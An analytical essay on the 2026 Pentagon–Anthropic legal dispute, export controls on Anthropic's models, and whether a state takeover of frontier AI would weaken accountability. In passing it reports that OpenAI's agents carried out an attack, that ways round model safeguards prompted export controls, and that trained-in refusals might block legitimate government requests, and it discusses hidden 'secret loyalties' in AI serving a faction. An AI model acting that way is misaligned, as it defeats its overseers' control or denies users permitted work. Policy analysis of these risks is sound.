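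Suppose an aircraft manufacturer builds a targeting system for the Pentagon and also uses Claude to run its payroll. The designation stops the manufacturer from making Anthropic a subcontractor on the targeting system, but it does not affect the payroll. When Hegseth announced the designation online, he wrote that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have included the payroll. The government's lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

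Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company could absorb the loss because most of its customers were commercial, and it still completed a record share sale in November. A smaller developer that relied on military contracts might have had to give in.

### Two courts disagree

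Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It filed one suit in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), because challenges under the 2018 Act go directly there. A federal trial court in San Francisco heard the other, which challenged the section 3252 designation and the wider bans Trump and Hegseth had announced.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had broken the law he relied on.

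The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later retreated from this claim, and undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Michael also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as adding to the risk, which supported the company's claim of retaliation.

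The government's behaviour weakened its case further. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans, but said the Pentagon could still choose its suppliers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

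Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and had filed a brief supporting the government.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term,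 rather than for supporting AI regulation. It also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

The majority's main concern is that a model trained to refuse some requests might refuse a legitimate one at a terrible moment, even if Anthropic has no secret access to Claude. But the evidence before Lin makes the examples less alarming. In one known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the overseas operation. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it. It could also simply have stopped buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer argued at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can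 Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 Act's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The courts disagree partly because the two laws are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the 2018 Act covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, steal data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it in the dictionary sense. But "otherwise manipulate" follows a list of hostile acts, which suggests that Congress meant something more sinister than a restriction the supplier openly declares. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's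 own statements about the law pointed to different threats.

Both courts applied the same Constitution to largely the same events, so the wording cannot explain why they disagreed about free speech. The majority's account fits a decision to stop buying Claude, but fits less well with a memo that described press statements as a security risk, or with Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

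On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force.

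### The June withdrawal order

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day. Keeping them available only to Americans would have been hard, because the company would have had to check every user's nationality.

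The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. It can send one without first publishing a rule or consulting anyone outside government. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the use of export controls on AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that, by Anthropic's account, the letter cited "national security authorities" and was a response to reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, apparently prompted the decision.

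The concern may have been justified, since Anthropic had withheld an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking skill, and a way around its successor's safeguards could have been dangerous. But the government published no test results and no standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to use. Transformer argued that, given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or trying to hurt a company they disliked.

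Few people could question the decision before it took effect. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, and members of Congress could ask questions afterwards, as they did at Kessler's hearing.

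Two weeks after the order, the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick's explanation was that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). It was not clear what had changed, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

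The order forced Anthropic to make a costly change it would not otherwise have made, which is more than most of the accountability channels achieved. In Bovens's terms, the order was control rather than accountability. It is also unclear whether it made anyone safer, because the public does not know whether Anthropic improved the safeguards before the models became available again.

### The unpublished access framework

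A June executive order also called for a voluntary framework under which the government could review a model for up to 30 days before release, focusing on cyber capabilities and other national security risks. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but by July the government had published no procedures or definition of covered models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

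OpenAI's next release showed that officials could press a developer without issuing a formal order. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organisations. Stratfor, the political risk analysis firm, reported that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and said the process should not become "the long-term default".

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still refusing to release information in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticises Trump, but its argument is plausible because a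 developer that refuses a voluntary review knows that the Commerce Department can stop its model with a letter, even without an explicit threat.

The government has a good reason to keep its cyber tests and the weaknesses it finds secret, because publishing them could help attackers. That reason does not apply to which models the framework covers, who makes the decision or how a developer can contest it. Without this information, competitors and legislators cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally.

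Controlling who can use a model also does little to reduce the risks of testing it internally, such as OpenAI's July breach, which involved a version of GPT-5.6.

### Refusing the government and obeying it

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had its own money, other customers and constitutional rights that it could defend in court. A government laboratory given the same order could not have sued. The lawsuit forced officials to produce their memo and emails, and a judge found that they had broken the law, but the Pentagon still excludes Anthropic. Government pressure does not always make developers more cautious, since in this case the government was penalising one for keeping safeguards.

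The June order was much harder to resist. In the Pentagon case, the D.C. Circuit took four weeks to deny Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the designation. The court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. The June export controls lasted less than three weeks. Other courts can act faster, but a developer facing such controls may get its models back sooner by negotiating than by suing.

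The government's ability to stop a model within hours would be valuable if the model were dangerous, but it would be just as useful to officials who wanted to punish a company, as Lin found this administration had done in the spring. The Commerce Department could act just as quickly, with less risk of such abuse, if it had to publish its reasons within a few days, leaving out anything that would help attackers, and defend them before a judge soon afterwards.

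## What would be lost if states took over frontier AI work

A state takeover might end the independence that let Anthropic challenge the Pentagon. But people use "takeover" for very different arrangements, some of which would leave most corporate accountability in place.

### Buying, directing and running

In the mildest arrangement, a government buys access to a model and uses it for intelligence, planning or paperwork. The company still decides what to train and when to release it. The main accountability problem is how the government uses the model, because the company may be unable to see that use.

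A government can also direct a private developer. It might require a licence before each release, vet the staff, claim priority access to computing power or vote as a shareholder. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) predicts that American control will grow in stages, starting with reporting duties, then permission for particular releases, then classified work in secure facilities. On this forecast, the government would seriously consider seizing a company only if those measures failed or a crisis struck.

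In a state-run project, officials would decide what to train and who could use it. Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI. The government could gain this control without owning the AI companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that it could monopolise the computing power that frontier training requires, which would in effect ban everyone else from training frontier models.

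American companies have more independence to lose than Chinese ones. The Chinese government can already steer its developers through data rules, model registration, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power, so it has little need to seize them. The Cairo Review adds that a nationalised Chinese laboratory might lose its best researchers.

### How to measure the loss

The loss from a state takeover is how much more an accountability channel constrains a company than its replacement would constrain a state.

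Suppose a company would make ten reckless decisions if left alone, and its board, staff and the courts together make it change two of them. Suppose also that a state project would make the same ten decisions if left alone, but would answer to legislators and official watchdogs. If they made it change none, the takeover would lose two corrections. If they made it change one, it would lose one, and if they made it change three, accountability would improve. The loss could exceed two only if the new overseers pushed the project into reckless decisions it would otherwise have avoided.

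A weak corporate record therefore limits how much could be lost in a takeover, but how well the replacement would work has to be estimated separately. The example makes that look easier than it is by giving the company and the state the same ten decisions. A government can do things with AI that a company cannot, such as using it to police its citizens, so its overseers would have more to prevent.

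### What happens to each channel

The table sets out what would probably happen in the United States.

| Channel | Government buys models | Government directs developers | Government runs the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Survives, because directors still decide what to build and sell | Weakens, because directors can add precautions but cannot overrule a lawful order | Vanishes, because officials take the decisions; elections and Senate confirmation replace it |
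| Staff | Mostly survives, though few employees know how agencies use the model | Weakens, because secrecy rules cover more of the work | Mostly vanishes, because leaking secrets is a crime; official complaint routes replace the press |
| Courts | Survive for commercial products, but secrecy can block claims over military use | Survive in part, because the company can challenge an order but may also cite it as a defence | Damages claims mostly vanish, because the state has broad immunity; judicial review replaces them |
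| Investors | Survive, because the company still needs capital | Weaken if the state becomes a large shareholder or guarantees revenue | Vanish, because there are no private shares; Congress's budget votes replace them |
| Regulators | Survive for ordinary products, but cannot easily inspect classified uses | Face a conflict if one agency both wants the model and judges its risks | State regulators mostly vanish, because they cannot regulate federal operations without Congress's consent; inspectors general and committees replace them |
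| Published promises | Survive, but the company may make exceptions for government customers | Weaken, because an order can override a promise | Vanish as a company's commitments; laws and public directives replace them, though officials can keep some directives secret |

US state governments have led on AI regulation while the federal government has played a limited role, according to *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025). A federal project would remove these more active regulators from the work they were beginning to supervise, and that loss could matter a good deal.

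Secrecy can make the courts a weaker check even when a private company does the work. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court, and judges have dismissed whole cases that could not proceed without that evidence. Since 1988 military contractors have also had a defence against claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Pentagon lawyers review new weapons for compliance with the law of war, but they work for the department buying the weapon and rarely publish their conclusions.

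Suing the government is harder still. Federal law lets people sue over officials' negligence but excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, which would probably include a decision to train or deploy a model. In 1947 fertiliser made for a government aid programme exploded at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court held in 1953 that the government was not liable, because the disputed decisions were matters of judgement. The victims received compensation only because Congress voted for it in 1955, eight years after the explosion.

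The National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which began in 2001 and which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, is a more encouraging precedent. In 2015 a federal appeals court found the programme unlawful and Congress ended it. They made the state give up something it wanted to keep, which is more than most corporate channels have achieved. But it took about fourteen years and an unauthorised leak, and Snowden faces criminal charges, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his equity in OpenAI.

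Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can investigate and report but cannot order a programme to stop. The defence secretary can block some of their inquiries on national security grounds, although Congress must be told. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice, but she did not reinstate them.

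Congress has a stronger power because it can refuse to fund a programme, but even this can have limited effect on classified work. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism, but allowed some of its tools to continue in secret intelligence programmes.

Better rules could strengthen the replacements. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that military and intelligence agencies rarely document their AI systems publicly, although failures there are especially likely to cause irreversible harm. They propose that every such programme keep a register of who approved each important decision. Officials could classify an entry's contents but not its existence. Legislators could make the register a condition of funding. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI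 Is the Best Chance* calls for a dedicated committee, which would give some members of Congress time to understand the programmes they fund.

The history of nuclear power is a warning about legislative oversight. Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946 and gave it unusual access to secret work. Critics came to see the committee as a promoter of the industry it supervised, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

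### The forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps as a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers, and did not expect outright government ownership.

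Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for a state takeover, including that a private company probably cannot protect its models from Chinese spies. His most interesting argument about accountability compares the checks on the military with those on AI companies. He argues that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, but a constitution, courts and officers who would refuse an illegal order stop them. These checks have lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures at AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". If AI much more intelligent than people would be the most powerful weapon in the world, he would rather rely on the older institutions to control it.

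This argument is serious because it does not assume that officials are wiser or kinder than executives. But the older institutions work best on programmes they know about. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of a government AI project. He also admits that hardly anyone has worked out how such a project's checks and balances would operate.

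Nuclear command is also a less reassuring model than he implies. Gibbons explains that an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. She compares this with the power of AI companies' chief executives to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. Transferring that power to a president would not by itself require a second person to agree to its use.

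Most of the political changes Aschenbrenner forecast had not happened by May 2026. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the leading companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the Defense Production Act had not been used for a government AI project. Some of the forecast's deadlines were still a year or more away.

### Control without ownership

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) think a single project is less likely than a slow accumulation of government powers. They list thirteen groups of measures, from oversight and customer checks to shareholdings and control of computing power, and expect the government to combine as many as it needs. Their main insight is that owning a developer is different from controlling it. A government that mostly cares about cyberattacks, weapons and China can control the related uses and leave the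 rest of the business alone.

Cheng and Katzke also explain why full nationalisation would be difficult. When they wrote, private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry, and companies such as Google and Microsoft had integrated their AI teams with the rest of their business. A forced sale would meet enormous legal and political resistance. One reader of their post objected that these obstacles would seem small if the government became truly frightened of superintelligence. They replied that politicians would probably take years to become that alarmed and would try the milder measures first.

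The events of 2026 fit their account better than Aschenbrenner's. In their account, the loss of accountability is also harder to notice. Congress would have to debate a law to nationalise OpenAI, but it might never vote on a series of contracts, clearance rules and export letters. Each could transfer a little authority from a board that outsiders can sue to officials they mostly can't sue.

### Proposals from 2026

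Ackerman (2026), one of several recent proposals for public ownership, argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the government should use the Defense Production Act to take the AI companies without paying for them. He considers this a question of sovereignty because the people running these companies say their products could kill vast numbers of people, the public cannot see what happens inside, and nobody elected them. The democratic argument is strong, but the legal route is weak. The Act lets a president put government orders first and direct supplies, which falls well short of taking ownership. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution also requires fair payment for property the government takes.

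Schneier and Sanders propose nationalisation only if financial markets reject OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's record share sale in November means this condition is far from being met. Their plan would turn research and product development into something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, run the data centres like public utilities, and put researchers on civil service pay. Nationalisation would remove the investors who reward speed, but it might also drive away the people who know how the models work.

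Senator Bernie Sanders would leave the companies in business but give the public half of their stock. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a seven-member commission that would vote the shares to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

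The commission would be a new accountability channel with the power to block models. But the fund would pay every American more than $1,000 a year at first. If blocking a model cut the fund's value by a tenth, each person's payment would fall by about $100, and the commission would have to defend that to voters. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that government seats in the boardroom would create perverse incentives, and an incentive to avoid blocking models seems likely.

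More limited state ownership has wider support. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman told Sanders he favoured public equity in AI companies, though not as much as 50 per cent. Trump said he would discuss a similar partnership with executives. His administration had already taken a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel.

In September Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a different kind of control, a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial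 superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The government would direct companies through published rules, and boards, staff and courts would still operate, so the bill could add to existing accountability instead of replacing it.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both government control and ownership of AI. He observes that every major technological revolution has led to calls for central management in the name of safety, security or sharing wealth. That history is a good reason to examine such calls closely, but it cannot prove that AI is no more dangerous than earlier technologies.

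### Was there much to lose?

The easiest argument for a state takeover is that corporate accountability has achieved too little to be missed. If boards, staff and courts rarely change what a company does, removing them cannot lose much. Aschenbrenner's remark about collapsed governance structures suggests a similar view.

The argument has limits. The known cases probably understate how much the accountability channels achieve, because deterrence rarely leaves a public trace. A modest constraint also becomes more valuable as models become more dangerous. Preventing one reckless release in ten would matter far more if each such release could kill thousands of people. Even if a state takeover would lose almost nothing, that alone would not justify it.

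Better evidence about a few decisions would help to settle this. If OpenAI disclosed that its safety committee had delayed a model for months against management's wishes, the case for companies would look stronger. Declassified records showing that a committee or an inspector general had stopped a secret weapons or cyber programme on safety grounds, over its leaders' objections, would strengthen the case for the state.

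### Channels that were getting stronger

A state takeover would also end corporate accountability channels that might still develop. Many of them are less than a year old, including the duties under SB 53, the outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, and California's lawsuit over the July breach. Courts took decades to work out who should pay for defective cars, so two years seems too short a time to judge AI liability.

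Suppose the channels of corporate accountability now change one reckless decision in ten and would change four in ten by 2032. If a state project began in 2028 and its overseers changed two in ten, it would look like an improvement at first but a loss by 2032.

This argument depends on having enough time. If AI systems take over most AI research before 2030, as some developers expect, the most dangerous decisions may come before the courts have settled even basic questions. It also depends on steady progress, yet Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the same year that outside evaluators arrived. State oversight could also improve, particularly if Congress created a specialised committee before a project began.

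The California case is a good test of whether the channels for holding companies accountable are getting stronger. A court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models, and that OpenAI obeyed at some expense, would be strong evidence that they are. So would a company cancelling a release because an embedded evaluator objected. If Congress overrides state laws and provides only weak federal rules, a government takeover of frontier AI work would sacrifice less future accountability.

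### Pressure to move faster

Some channels of accountability push companies towards speed. Investors want growth, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees defended both their chief executive and a valuable share sale. Removing those pressures could make developers more careful. Schneier and Sanders argue that a public laboratory could end the competing training runs that companies use to impress investors and limit training to what the public thinks is worth the cost.

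But a state has its own reasons to hurry. The commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AI wanted one "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" the technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a national project would face pressure to develop and deploy quickly for national advantage, and would make other countries feel threatened. Cheng and Katzke expect that the American government won't slow frontier development without an international agreement that includes China.

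The original Manhattan Project had no shareholders, and it kept going after its first justification had disappeared. The United States began it because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building one, but almost all his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

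In their Forethought note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe one way centralisation could reduce the pressure. Combining every company's computing power might give the United States a longer lead over China, which would leave it time to pause. But China might respond by centralising too, and a government that had justified its project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop.

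Removing investors would therefore help only if the government faced less pressure than they did. A verified agreement with China to limit training would be the best sign that it did. A law that let an independent body halt the project would also help, especially if the body had already used its power while China was catching up.

### Developers that watch one another

A single project would also lose the checks that separate developers provide. Hadshar and Davidson worry especially about secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. A single project could probably install these with less risk that anyone able to find them would look. It could keep its best models for itself because it would have no competitors. There is also only one president for it to become close to. All this would make it easier for a few people to seize power.

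They think centralisation is "probably net bad" for this reason, but they are open about being unsure. They think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

In 2026, outside organisations found problems with developers' AI systems. Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Amazon reportedly warned about one of Anthropic's models, which led The Cairo Review to suggest that cloud providers could become informal regulators. But Amazon also sells its own AI models, so its motives are hard to judge.

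Separate companies can also check the government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. The definition of loss excludes this check because it counts only constraints on developers. But Anthropic's refusal was easier to get around because the government had several suppliers.

Having several developers also creates more opportunities for disaster. Suppose one project has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system. If five projects each had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one losing control would be about 23 per cent. Mutual scrutiny would have to cut each project's risk to about 1 per cent for the five together to match the single project. Real risks are not independent, because developers use similar methods and copy one another's mistakes, so the true gap is probably smaller. The calculation also covers only accidents and omits the danger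 of a deliberate seizure of power, which several projects are better placed to prevent.

Hadshar and Davidson accept that the case for several projects would be much weaker if only a single project could keep its models safe from theft. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that, without the government's help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing models. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies, though they say they are not experts on security.

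They also suggest a compromise in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests, then share slightly less advanced models with private companies to adapt and sell. Those companies would still have boards, investors and customers, and their engineers could look for hidden flaws in the shared models. But the most dangerous system would stay inside the project, and its limits would depend on government policy. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a project from ignoring its limits once it became very powerful, and say they have not yet seen a plan that is nearly robust enough.
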